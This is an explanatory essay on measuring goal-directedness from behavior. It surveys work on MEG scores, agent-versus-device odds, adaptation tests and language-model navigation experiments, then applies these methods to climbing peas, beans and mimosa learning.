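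The observer's computing power also matters. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A falling stone is better described as a device, since a wish to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. Their opposite example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. The network plays well even without looking ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words, so an observer with limited time gains a lot by assuming the goal.

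An observer with unlimited computing power could include every computable device and weight each one by 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the length of its program in bits. Some of these devices contain a complete program for planning toward goals. If that program takes 1,000 bits, the agent hypothesis can never lead by more than about 1,000 bits, however long the observer watches. The Martians are in a similar position, since they can restate any goal as a mechanism by adding a fixed number of bits.

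For a more realistic observer, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices that take a long time to compute. But if the agents' planning is not penalized too, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description, so that a 20-bit goal gets a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰. That may be reasonable, but doubling is only an example of a correction, and a different one could reverse a close verdict. A figure such as 940 to 1 is therefore useful mainly for comparing records under fixed assumptions.

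### Is successful prediction enough?

Realists about goals object that an observer may find it useful to treat something as having a goal when it has none. Dennett himself gives an example. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best, and used this idea to protect a water pump. The prediction worked, but hardly anyone would say that lightning wants anything. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore attribute to Dennett and others the view that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is practically indispensable. On this view, called *instrumentalism*, such talk is a tool for prediction and not a description of what exists.

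As Dennett reports his view, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought successful prediction was not enough to show that beliefs and desires are real. The pattern we see in behavior must also exist, with less noise, in structures inside the brain. Dennett answers that the pattern in behavior could be real even if the brain contains no such cleaner version. He made a second set of frames by scattering dots around five centers, which gave the bars blurred edges. He then repeatedly let small groups of neighboring dots "vote" on their color, and fairly sharp edges appeared, although nothing in the program specified where they should be. Orderly behavior could likewise result from many small processes, none of which contains a neat statement of the goal.

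This is a good answer to Fodor, but it does not deal with the lightning. Dennett deals with that case by appealing to differences of degree. A thermostat's control unit could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it wants anything specific to heat. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would fit almost no other job. The richer a system's connections to the world, the fewer goals fit its behavior. This helps explain how a system can have one goal and not another, but a realist can still ask whether it has any goals at all.

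Dennett accepts that sometimes no fact determines which of two goals a person has. Two people may interpret a woman, Ella, differently, each predicting her behavior well overall but failing on different occasions. One expects her to order steak, the other lobster, and each treats their own failures as noise. The philosopher Donald Davidson compares such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because the interpretations make different predictions, whereas a fixed rule converts any Fahrenheit reading to the same temperature in Celsius. How well each interpretation predicts Ella's behavior is still an objective fact.

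In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett is closer to the realists than his reputation suggests. He says that all real goals ultimately come from the situation of a living thing that protects itself, and that the intentional stance works whether or not the goals we assign are genuine. By his own account, then, we cannot use successful prediction to tell which goals are genuine.

In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld simulator, for example, an experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves. If the experimenter steered it straight to the balloon, the odds of 940 to 1 would still be correct for those moves, but the goal would be the experimenter's. The observer cannot learn this from the calculation, because it covers only the system the observer chose beforehand, and here that system excludes the experimenter.

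## Scoring behavior and seeing how the score changes with grain

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal hypothesis with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues' calculation compares agents with devices. The paper's score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures, in nats, how much better the hypothesis "it is pursuing this goal" predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Because MEG is computed from named variables, an observer can change the grain of the record and work out how the score changes.

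### A mouse and some cheese

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The score takes four steps to compute:

1. Name the variables. Here they are the cheese's position, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese.
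2. Propose a goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
3. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of success. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, take the most random behavior that achieves it, so that the hypothesis assumes as little as possible beyond the goal.
4. Choose the level that best predicts the actual moves, and subtract how well random guessing predicts them.

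For a single choice, the third step gives move *d* in situation *s* the probability

*P*(*d* | *s*) = *e*^(*βU*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ *e*^(*βU*(*d*′, *s*))

where the sum covers all available moves *d*′. The number *β* measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At 0 it moves at random, and as *β* grows it almost always makes the best move. The value that fits the 80 percent mouse is ln 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

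The average log probability of this mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, with *β* equal to −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse gets its results by accident. They suggest adding a minus sign to such scores for anyone who wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

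Now suppose the observer records the mouse's moves but not the cheese's position. The perfect mouse goes left half the time and right half the time. Without the cheese's position, neither direction has a higher expected utility, so the best available prediction is 50% for each. The score falls from 0.69 to 0, and watching more trials would not raise it.

Recording whether the mouse ate would not raise the score either, since MEG measures only how well the observer can predict the mouse's moves from what the record shows it responding to. But a thousand meals in a thousand trials would strongly suggest that the record is missing something. An observer who gets a score near 0 should check whether the process succeeds more often than it would by chance.

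### A walker, step by step and overall

The next example is an original illustration, not one of MacDermott and colleagues'. A walker steps toward a target with probability 0.55 and away from it with probability 0.45, whatever happened before. Each step scores

0.55 ln 0.55 + 0.45 ln 0.45 + ln 2 = 0.005 nats

which is almost nothing. One observer keeps a record of every step and adds up the scores. Another keeps only one coarse fact about the whole walk, whether the walker's net movement was toward the target. The numbers of steps are odd so that the walk cannot end in a tie.

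| Steps | Total for the detailed record | Probability of net movement toward the target | Score for the coarse fact | Share of the evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 65% |
| 101 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 51% |
| 1,001 | 5.01 | 0.999 | 0.69 | 14% |

Over 1,001 steps, the detailed record provides evidence equivalent to odds of about 150 to 1 against a random walk (*e*^5.01), while the coarse fact provides odds of only about 2 to 1. The coarse fact may still look more impressive because it concentrates the remaining evidence in one judgment. Predictions of the net movement based on the goal are wrong less than once in a thousand walks, while predictions of each step are wrong 45 percent of the time.

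The two observers could easily disagree about whether the walker is goal-directed without either making a mistake. The observer with the detailed record can work out the other's score, but the other can't do the reverse, because many different walks produce the same net movement.

A badly chosen coarse fact can also make an aimless process look purposeful. Suppose the observer asks whether the walker is at least 21 steps closer to the target after 101 steps. A random walker gets that much closer only about 2 percent of the time. MEG's chance baseline treats yes and no as equally likely, so the random walker scores 0.58 nats for apparently avoiding the target.

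The observer can prevent this by comparing the coarse fact with what random steps would produce instead of with a coin toss. The random walker then scores 0. With this correction, no coarse description can carry more evidence than the detailed record it came from, which is a standard result in information theory. Net movement over an odd number of steps needs no correction because a random walker is equally likely to end up on either side.

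### Comparing scores at different grains

A choice among *n* options can score at most ln *n*, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that the maximum for a series of choices is the sum of the maximums for each choice. Suppose a mouse runs straight to cheese ten squares away. An observer who describes the run as one choice between left and right can give it at most 0.69 nats. The maximum for the same run rises to 6.9 nats if the observer describes it as ten choices between forward and back, and to 13.9 if each step allows four directions.

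MacDermott and colleagues consider the rising ceiling reasonable, because a longer series of choices gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. But an observer who compares raw scores at different grains may mistake a difference in the number of recorded choices for a difference in goal-directedness. Dividing each score by its ceiling avoids this. If each description allows only one best choice at every point, the perfect run scores 100 percent in all three.

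The normalized score still depends on the grain. The walker's individual steps score 0.7 percent of the maximum, however long the walk, while its net movement scores 5 percent after 11 steps, 37 percent after 101 and 99 percent after 1,001. The percentage measures how predictable the walker is at a given grain, while the total score measures how much evidence there is. An observer needs to report both, along with the number of choices and the options at each.

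A low percentage may also mean that the goal is easy to reach. In an open grid where two of the four directions are equally good, even a perfect mouse scores only half the ceiling for that move, because the goal does not predict which of the two it will take.

### How far ahead the observer has to look

Some goals lie beyond the end of the record, and MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that can help with them. Let *D* be the system's decisions, *T* a later outcome and *S* the states in between. Suppose *S* *screens off* *T*, which means that once someone knows *S*, knowing *D* as well would reveal nothing more about *T*. Then

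MEG for *T* ≤ MEG for *S*

where each score uses whichever utility function over that variable predicts the decisions best. A system directed at the later outcome therefore scores at least as high for the intermediate states.

For example, suppose a gardener waters a seedling. Watering today affects whether the soil is damp tomorrow, which affects whether the seedling is alive next week. The seedling survives with probability 0.9 in damp soil and 0.2 in dry soil. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, an observer can give damp soil a utility of 0.9 and dry soil 0.2. The expected utility of any way of watering is then the same whether the observer scores tomorrow's soil or next week's seedling. Any prediction about the watering that can be made by scoring the seedling can therefore also be made by scoring the soil. The best prediction based on the soil is thus at least as good as the best one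 based on the seedling.

MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate state a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because the gardener seems to want damp soil for its own sake. They conclude that an observer need not look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of goal-directedness, and that an agent pursuing a goal for next week must also be pursuing one for tomorrow.

That conclusion holds only if the gardener's decision affects next week entirely through the states recorded for tomorrow. If the gardener also pays a neighbor to water the seedling at the weekend, that affects its survival without changing tomorrow's soil, so the observer has to add the arrangement to the record. The condition can also fail if the record is too coarse. If survival depends on exactly how wet the soil is, recording only "damp or dry" misses part of the decision's effect.

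The mouse's final position does not screen off whether it gets the cheese, because the cheese's location affects both the mouse's move and the result. The perfect mouse scores 0.69 for getting the cheese but 0 for its final position alone, since it ends up on each side half the time. If the observer records the mouse's position and the cheese's location together, the score is 0.69 again.

The converse of the theorem also doesn't hold. A gardener who aims for damp soil may not care about the seedling, so a short record can show that a process steers toward something nearby without showing what further goal, if any, it has.

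### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. At each step there is a 30 percent chance that wind blows it one extra square up. The agent gains 10 points for entering the goal square, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

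In one experiment, they lengthened the goal from one square to four and scored the best strategy for each version. They computed one score for the stated goal and another for the most predictive goal that a neural network could find:

| Length of the goal, in squares | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
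| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A longer goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This explains why the first column of scores falls overall, though not why it rises slightly at the end. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal made up of only those squares predicts its path better.

This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's question of how to tell a general goal from a more specific one. If an agent could satisfy the general goal in several ways but consistently uses only one, the specific goal gets a higher MEG score. But "this piece" and "any piece" get the same score if the record contains only one piece of cheese, because they predict the same moves.

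For a single goal square, a search over all goals should score at least as high as the stated goal, but it scored 34.3 instead of 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best answer, so its result is only a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent chose at random some of the time. When it did so 10 percent of the time, it scored 2.4 for the stated goal and 26.1 for the best goal found. At 50 percent, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 percent both were below 0.1.

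The score of 2.4 is low for an agent that follows its best strategy nine times out of ten. This is probably because MEG models serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent's random choices are as likely to take it toward the cliff as in any other direction. Orseau and colleagues instead assume a fixed error rate, which would suit this agent better. An observer's assumptions about mistakes can therefore change the score even when the goal, the record and the grain stay the same.

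### What the score can miss

MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system is steering, the score may be misleadingly low. But any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model on how well it is directed toward producing its own text.

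They also warn that the score may depend on whether the observer records an outcome in detail or only as a yes or no. Suppose a shopper always goes to the third of eight shops in a row. If the observer records which shop the shopper enters, the goal "reach the third shop" scores ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the observer records only whether the shop is among the first four, no goal defined on that record can distinguish the third shop from the other three, and the score drops to ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

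MEG can also give the highest possible score to a broken thermostat, an example from Abel and colleagues. If an observer lists many possible settings and proposes the goal "20°", that goal will predict the thermostat's constant output perfectly. The score is high because MEG compares the output with random output, which is much less predictable. An observer should therefore also compare the goal with simple mechanical rules, as Orseau and colleagues do, or disturb the room.

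A MEG score applies only to the conditions in which the system acted. A mouse that has always found cheese on the right will score equally well for wanting cheese and for wanting to go right, until someone moves the cheese. Two nearly identical strategies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can use an agent's past behavior to predict what it will do in a new environment, assuming a model of the world guides the agent.

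To compute MEG, the observer must also be able to run other strategies in the same environment and see what they achieve. This is easy in CliffWorld but rarely possible with a firm or a market.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as anything that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if its actions had different effects. Testing for agency therefore means changing the conditions and seeing whether the policy changes. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

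A mouse on ice illustrates the test. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the opposite way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese should switch.

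A further experiment can show whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese.

The change to the ice has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing the mouse on the ice many times, so that it can adjust its policy after earlier trials. The mouse can adapt if the experimenter changes the ice in every trial, but if the change affects only one trial, the mouse has no earlier experience of it and will probably choose as before. An observer who watches only that trial could wrongly conclude that the mouse is not an agent.

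For many systems, the result also depends on what kind of adaptation the observer counts. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, though it could get the maximum MEG score for keeping an ordinary room warm. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

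They conclude the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it receives. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the program generally cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process can, because training in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

The same reasoning extends to evolution, which Kenton and colleagues do not discuss. An individual's knee-jerk reflex would continue even if it became harmful, but natural selection might weaken it over many generations.

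| System | Adapts within a run? | Adapts by training? | Adapts by redesign? | Adapts by evolution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | No | No | No | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Frozen policy with no memory | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knee jerk | No | Hardly | No | Probably |
| Informed person | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |

Some frozen programs belong between the rows. For example, a program that records its recent moves may detect that its controls are reversed and compensate without further training.

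Each column requires a different observation window. Rewiring the heater for an hour tests only whether the thermostat adapts within a run. An experimenter has to retrain the program to learn about adaptation through training, and has to wait for generations or infer what would happen to learn about adaptation through evolution. "The thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat is part of an agent" can therefore both be true if the first is about the device over an hour and the second includes its designers over a year.

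Kenton and colleagues emphasize that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But including that process changes whose goal the observer is testing. A thermostat's designers might adapt it to save energy, increase sales or satisfy a regulator, none of which has to be the thermostat's goal.

### How the variables change the agents found

Leaving a variable out of a causal model can change what seems to originate an action, as the example of the heated room showed. Kenton and colleagues show that it can also change what counts as the goal. In one example, a blueprint determines how a factory builds a thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the designer chooses the blueprint to get correct readings. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, building the thermometer becomes the decision. If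 the modeler leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. These descriptions are compatible because each covers part of the same chain.

Grain can also change the number of agents in a model. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic tries to predict the rewards of actions, and the actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. A detailed model contains two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser model treats the whole system as one agent that seeks rewards by influencing its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate but find the incentive to influence the surroundings easier to identify in the coarser one.

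Another objection is to the test itself. It requires the modeler to separate ordinary variables from *mechanism variables*, which govern how the ordinary ones affect each other. The mouse's position is an ordinary variable, and the slipperiness of the ice is a mechanism variable. MacDermott and colleagues object that a modeler can write essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables, but the test finds an agent only in the version that has them. A comment on the LessWrong page *discovering agents* also calls the distinction arbitrary.

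The idea of repeated trials partly answers this objection by defining a mechanism as whatever an experimenter changes for all trials, and an ordinary variable as anything that can change in a single trial. This distinction has a practical meaning only after the observer decides how long a trial lasts. For a shop that changes its prices every week, a lasting change in customers' habits could count as a mechanism on the scale of days and an ordinary event on the scale of decades.

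MEG and the adaptation test work best together. MEG gives a graded score for behavior under known conditions, while the adaptation test can distinguish an agent that wants cheese from one that habitually turns right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under deliberately changed conditions, which would combine the two, but they leave this to future work.

### Other measures and a look inside

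Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not require the observer to propose a particular goal. They ask whether a policy looks more like one that someone produced by optimizing for a randomly chosen reward or like one that someone picked at random. Their score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

*G* = *P*(policy | chosen to earn rewards) / *P*(policy | chosen at random)

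A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy can estimate *G*. If it gives a policy a 90 percent probability of coming from the reward-seeking group, the estimate is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

In small simulated environments with ten states and four actions, the best clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy kept the agent in place. Under policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed, the agent stayed in place less often and reached more new states. A process whose goal is to remain in place might therefore score poorly.

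Another version puts rewards in only a few places, which should favor policies that look further ahead. How far ahead depends partly on the *discount rate*, the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. The measure therefore has a time horizon built in. Xu and Rivera use 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of its full value. At 0.5 it would count for 0.1 percent, and a policy aimed at a distant reward might look pointless.

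They also trained three versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems, using the errors on one token (a word or word fragment), ten tokens, or all tokens. A classifier using the models' internal activity could rank the three versions correctly, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the classifier can detect differences in training, but it is weak evidence about goals, because a model trained on fewer tokens does not obviously have more of a goal.

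Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that classifiers can find goals inside networks at all. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and found that classifiers could not tell from the networks' raw weights which task each had learned. The failure may come from using raw weights, since two networks can produce similar internal activity from very different weights. Xu and Rivera's classifier used internal activity instead.

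*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier measures, including MEG, for confusing goal-directedness with ability. The mouse on ice shows the problem. If it can see the cheese and always chooses the correct side but slips 25 percent of the time, its choices score 0.69 nats. Its final positions score only 0.13, the same as those of a sure-footed mouse that chooses correctly 75 percent of the time. The paper proposes measuring what a model can do and then how fully it uses those abilities to pursue a given goal. This could distinguish a clumsy system from an indifferent one, provided that the system performs as well as it can when researchers measure its abilities.

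*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioral tests with measurements inside the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, one move at a time. It chose the best possible move less often in larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, had no significant effect.

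One of their experiments resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether something is only a means to an end. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Where two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with a useless key 67 percent of the time. The model therefore went for the key mostly to open the door, but also had some tendency to go for it when it was useless. An observer who had watched only the runs with a door could not have distinguished that tendency from the use of the key to open the door.

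Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to decode the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned about its next move. Before reasoning, the activity contained a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. After reasoning, it contained more about the next move and less about the map. A researcher who looked only at the later activity could therefore underestimate how far ahead the model had been planning.

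## Judging a slow process: plants

A climbing shoot takes an hour or more to swing around once, so most people who judge whether it has goals have watched it only on film. Darwin observed the plants directly for *The Movements and Habits of Climbing Plants*. In hot weather, his hop shoots took an average of 2 hours and 8 minutes per revolution. A *Ceropegia* on his study table traced a circle more than five feet across, its tip moving 32 or 33 inches an hour, about as fast as the tip of a 13-centimeter minute hand. Darwin wrote that it circled night and day "in search of some object round which to twine." Like Fechner, he used the language of goals without having seen a time-lapse film.

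### What time-lapse adds and leaves out

Playback speed varies widely between films. A 100-minute swing lasts 0.4 seconds in Mancuso's film and 3.3 seconds in those by Raja and colleagues. The same kind of movement would therefore look frantic in Mancuso's film and much slower in the others.

A film also leaves out what happens between frames. The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves within seconds of a disturbance and may reopen them within minutes. A camera taking one frame every ten minutes could miss the whole event, and viewers would conclude that the plant only grows.

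The surroundings are usually out of view as well. Raja and colleagues enclosed each bean in a plain white cylinder. This spread the light evenly, but it left nothing in view that moved at a familiar pace, as the joggers did behind the blob in Morewedge and colleagues' animation.

*The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880) describes how Charles Darwin and his son Francis recorded plant movement before time-lapse film. They glued a thin glass filament with a bead of black wax to the plant and fixed a card with a dot on it behind the bead. Looking through a glass plate, they lined up the bead with the dot, marked the spot on the glass in ink, and repeated this at intervals. They then joined the marks with straight lines, which gave them a still drawing of the movement, with no playback speed.

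The method itself distorted the movement. The lines were angular, and Darwin and Darwin noted that marks every minute or two would have produced smoother curves. With the plate at a common distance of seven inches, the tracing magnified the movement 15 times. Darwin and Darwin checked the method's accuracy by sliding an inanimate object along a straight edge, and the tracing was very nearly straight.

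Films need a similar check. A researcher could use a motor to turn a wire at a plant's pace near a pole, film it, and ask viewers whether the wire is trying to reach the pole. If many say yes, their judgments of real plants deserve less weight.

### Peas and beans near a pole

Umberto Castiello, a psychologist who studies how people and animals grasp things, writes in *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative Psychology Perspective* (2023) that tendrils remind him of a hand preparing to take hold of an object. He and his coauthors built that comparison into their measurements. Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible control of movement in plants*, treated the two tips of a pea's tendrils as a thumb and forefinger. They filmed peas at one frame every three minutes, with a wooden pole 12 centimeters away or with no pole, and reported these medians:

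| Measure | No pole | Thin pole (1.2 cm) | Thick pole (3 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of the tendrils, mm per minute | 0.88 | 1.90 | 1.21 |
| Maximum speed, mm per minute | 5.24 | 12.13 | 6.65 |
| Widest opening between the tips, mm | 52.1 | 45.6 | 37.4 |
| When the widest opening occurred, as a share of the movement | 33% | 88% | 80% |

Photographs of the two poles produced no such difference. Guerra and colleagues conclude that a pea plant perceives a support, registers its thickness and plans its movement before touching it.

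Observation ended when the tendrils began to coil around the pole or, if there was no pole, just before the plant fell over. The 88 and 33 percent in the last row are therefore positions in observation windows that ended at different events, which makes them hard to compare. The comparison between thin and thick poles avoids this problem because both windows ended when coiling began.

That comparison has a different weakness. The tendrils opened less for the thicker pole, whereas a human hand opens wider for a thicker object. Guerra and colleagues suggest that thick poles are harder to grip and that the plant saves energy, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. They also used one-tailed tests, which suit a direction predicted in advance. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value for the opening, from .044 to .09. The difference in maximum speed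 (p = .001) would still be significant.

Unlike the poles, the photographs were flat, hung on the chamber wall and had no part in the soil. Guerra and colleagues proposed that peas might sense a pole by light, airborne chemicals or echoes, but later experiments suggest that the roots are involved. *When two become one* (2025) concludes that the roots play a pivotal role in sensing a support and that this information affects how the plant climbs. If so, a camera above the soil records the tendril's response but not the sensing in the roots that influences it.

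Raja and colleagues avoided the comparison with hands and asked whether a pole changes the pattern of a bean's swings. They used three measures to compare ten beans that each had a pole 30 centimeters away with ten that had none. The first measure, how far the movement departs from a simple regular swing, showed no effect of the pole.

The second measure was *sample entropy*, which is low when stretches of a record that match for two points usually match at the third. The pole lowered it by a statistically significant but very small amount. In the fitted model, the chance that a match continued in the middle of the record was about 67 percent with a pole and 66 percent without.

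The third measure, complexity, shows whether irregularity persists when the fastest movements are removed. With a pole present, it persisted, but only in three of the six time windows and at two of the seven scales. Raja and colleagues chose these windows and scales by looking at the averages before testing them, so the test was likely to confirm what they had seen. The evidence that a pole affects beans at a distance is suggestive, and it would be stronger if a new experiment found the effect in the same windows.

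### Moving the pole

The poles in these experiments did not move, so the results cannot show whether a plant corrects its course. An experimenter could test this by moving the pole during the approach. The outcomes below are invented, but the timings are realistic. *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness* (2022) reports that a pea's longest circuits take 105 to 153 minutes and the whole approach takes about 27 to 43 hours, which leaves time for at least ten circuits.

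An experimenter could wait until the plant is halfway through its approach, then pull up the pole and move it a quarter turn around the plant, keeping it at the same distance. In comparison pots, the experimenter would pull up the pole and return it to the same hole, because disturbing the roots could itself change the movement.

For the disturbance test, the variable should be the direction of each circuit's center, because the tip points in every direction during a circuit. Suppose a circuit takes two hours and the center is 90° off after the move, then 60°, 40°, 27° and 18° off after successive circuits. Each circuit removes a third of the error, which gives a correction time of about five hours (2 ÷ ln 1.5). A frame every 3 to 10 minutes provides 12 to 40 positions per circuit, enough to locate its center, and 15 hours of filming covers three correction times. The shoot passes the test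 if the comparison plants do not turn.

Half an hour of filming is too short to locate the center. Someone who looks once a day may find the tendrils wrapped around the pole in its new place, but this apparent success does not require steering. Darwin explained how a twining stem climbs without steering. The stem revolves, a support stops the part that touches it, and the free end keeps revolving and so winds around the support. A tendril that swept around blindly and gripped whatever it touched would also catch the pole in either place, as long as both were within reach.

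The prediction test compares the goal with rules like this one. The goal predicts almost nothing from frame to frame, because a circling tip moves toward the pole only about half the time. Suppose the center of the circuit moves toward the new position in 8 of 10 circuits. The MEG score is then 0.19 nats per circuit, or 1.9 nats in all, which favors the goal over chance by about 7 to 1. If the observer records only whether the tendrils reached the pole, the goal and the blind sweep may predict the same result.

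The goal therefore predicts the plant's movement best when an observer describes it one whole circuit at a time. Even then, the rule "bend toward the side where the pole is detected" predicts the movement just as well and is about as simple. This rule is the kind of tropism that Taiz had in mind.

To test for adaptation, the experimenter has to change what leaning toward the pole achieves. A motor could move the pole away whenever the circuits shifted toward it and bring it closer whenever they shifted away. A plant with a fixed rule would keep leaning toward the pole, while one that adapted would start to lean away. A single approach may be too short to show adaptation, so the record should cover several leaves, each with its own tendrils.

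There are hints that peas adapt over that time. In *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants*, Guerra, Bruno and colleagues (2024) compared movements at different leaves and suggested that the plant develops its grasp by trial and error. But later leaves grow on a larger plant, which could improve the grasp without learning. *Decision-Making Underlying Support-Searching in Pea Plants* (2023) recounts Darwin's observation that tendrils of *Bignonia capreolata* seized sticks that were too thick and then let go. This is a correction, but a fixed rule to release anything too thick to hold would have the same result.

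With these invented results, and a guess for the test with the motor, the verdicts would be:

| Test | Sampling interval | Observation window | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | 3 to 10 minutes, averaged over each circuit | 15 hours after the move | The shoot steers toward the pole |
| Prediction | One direction per circuit, about 2 hours | 10 circuits, about 20 hours | The goal beats chance but not a tropism |
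| Adaptation | One result per leaf | Several leaves, days to weeks | Probably no change of rule |

An observer could, without contradiction, judge the pea to be goal-directed in the cybernetic sense, a borderline case for the intentional stance, and not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition unless the system boundary included the evolution of peas.

### Mimosa and the falling pot

A plant that changed its rule would be learning, and some researchers say plants can learn. Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested mimosas for *habituation*, a weakening response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*. They dropped 56 potted plants 15 centimeters onto foam, 60 times in a row, and repeated this seven times in a day. The leaves folded at first, but some began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end of the day they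 had stopped closing.

Leaves would also stop closing if they were tired, so Gagliano and colleagues then shook the plants for five seconds. The leaves folded, so they were still able to close, and ten minutes later another series of drops again had little effect. Plants in dim light, which are harmed most by losing photosynthesis, habituated faster.

The evidence about memory depends on when the researchers measured the leaves. Six days later, plants kept in dim light responded as they had at the end of training, while those in bright light had lost part of the change. But the researchers took these measurements only after all 60 drops in the retest. Since habituation can begin within six drops, a plant that had forgotten everything could have learned again by then. Gagliano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some plants did not fully close even at the start of the retest. Measuring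 after every drop would have shown whether the plants remembered.

In another group, the change was still present after 28 days, even though the plants had been moved to different light. This is good evidence that experience had a lasting effect. It is weaker evidence of goals, because the plants were dropped whether or not their leaves folded. To test whether mimosas respond to the consequences of folding, an experimenter would need to make folding prevent harm in one group but not in another.

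### Peas, fans and a failed replication

In associative learning, an organism comes to treat one event as a sign of another, as Pavlov's dogs did with a sound and food. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in darkness at the base of Y-shaped pipes. For three days, a fan blew in one arm before and during each hour-long session of blue light. For some seedlings the light came from the same arm as the fan, and for others from the opposite one. The light changed arms between sessions, so only the fan predicted where it would appear. On the fourth day, 26 seedlings got the fan without the light, placed so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one last lit. Another 19 got neither fan nor light.

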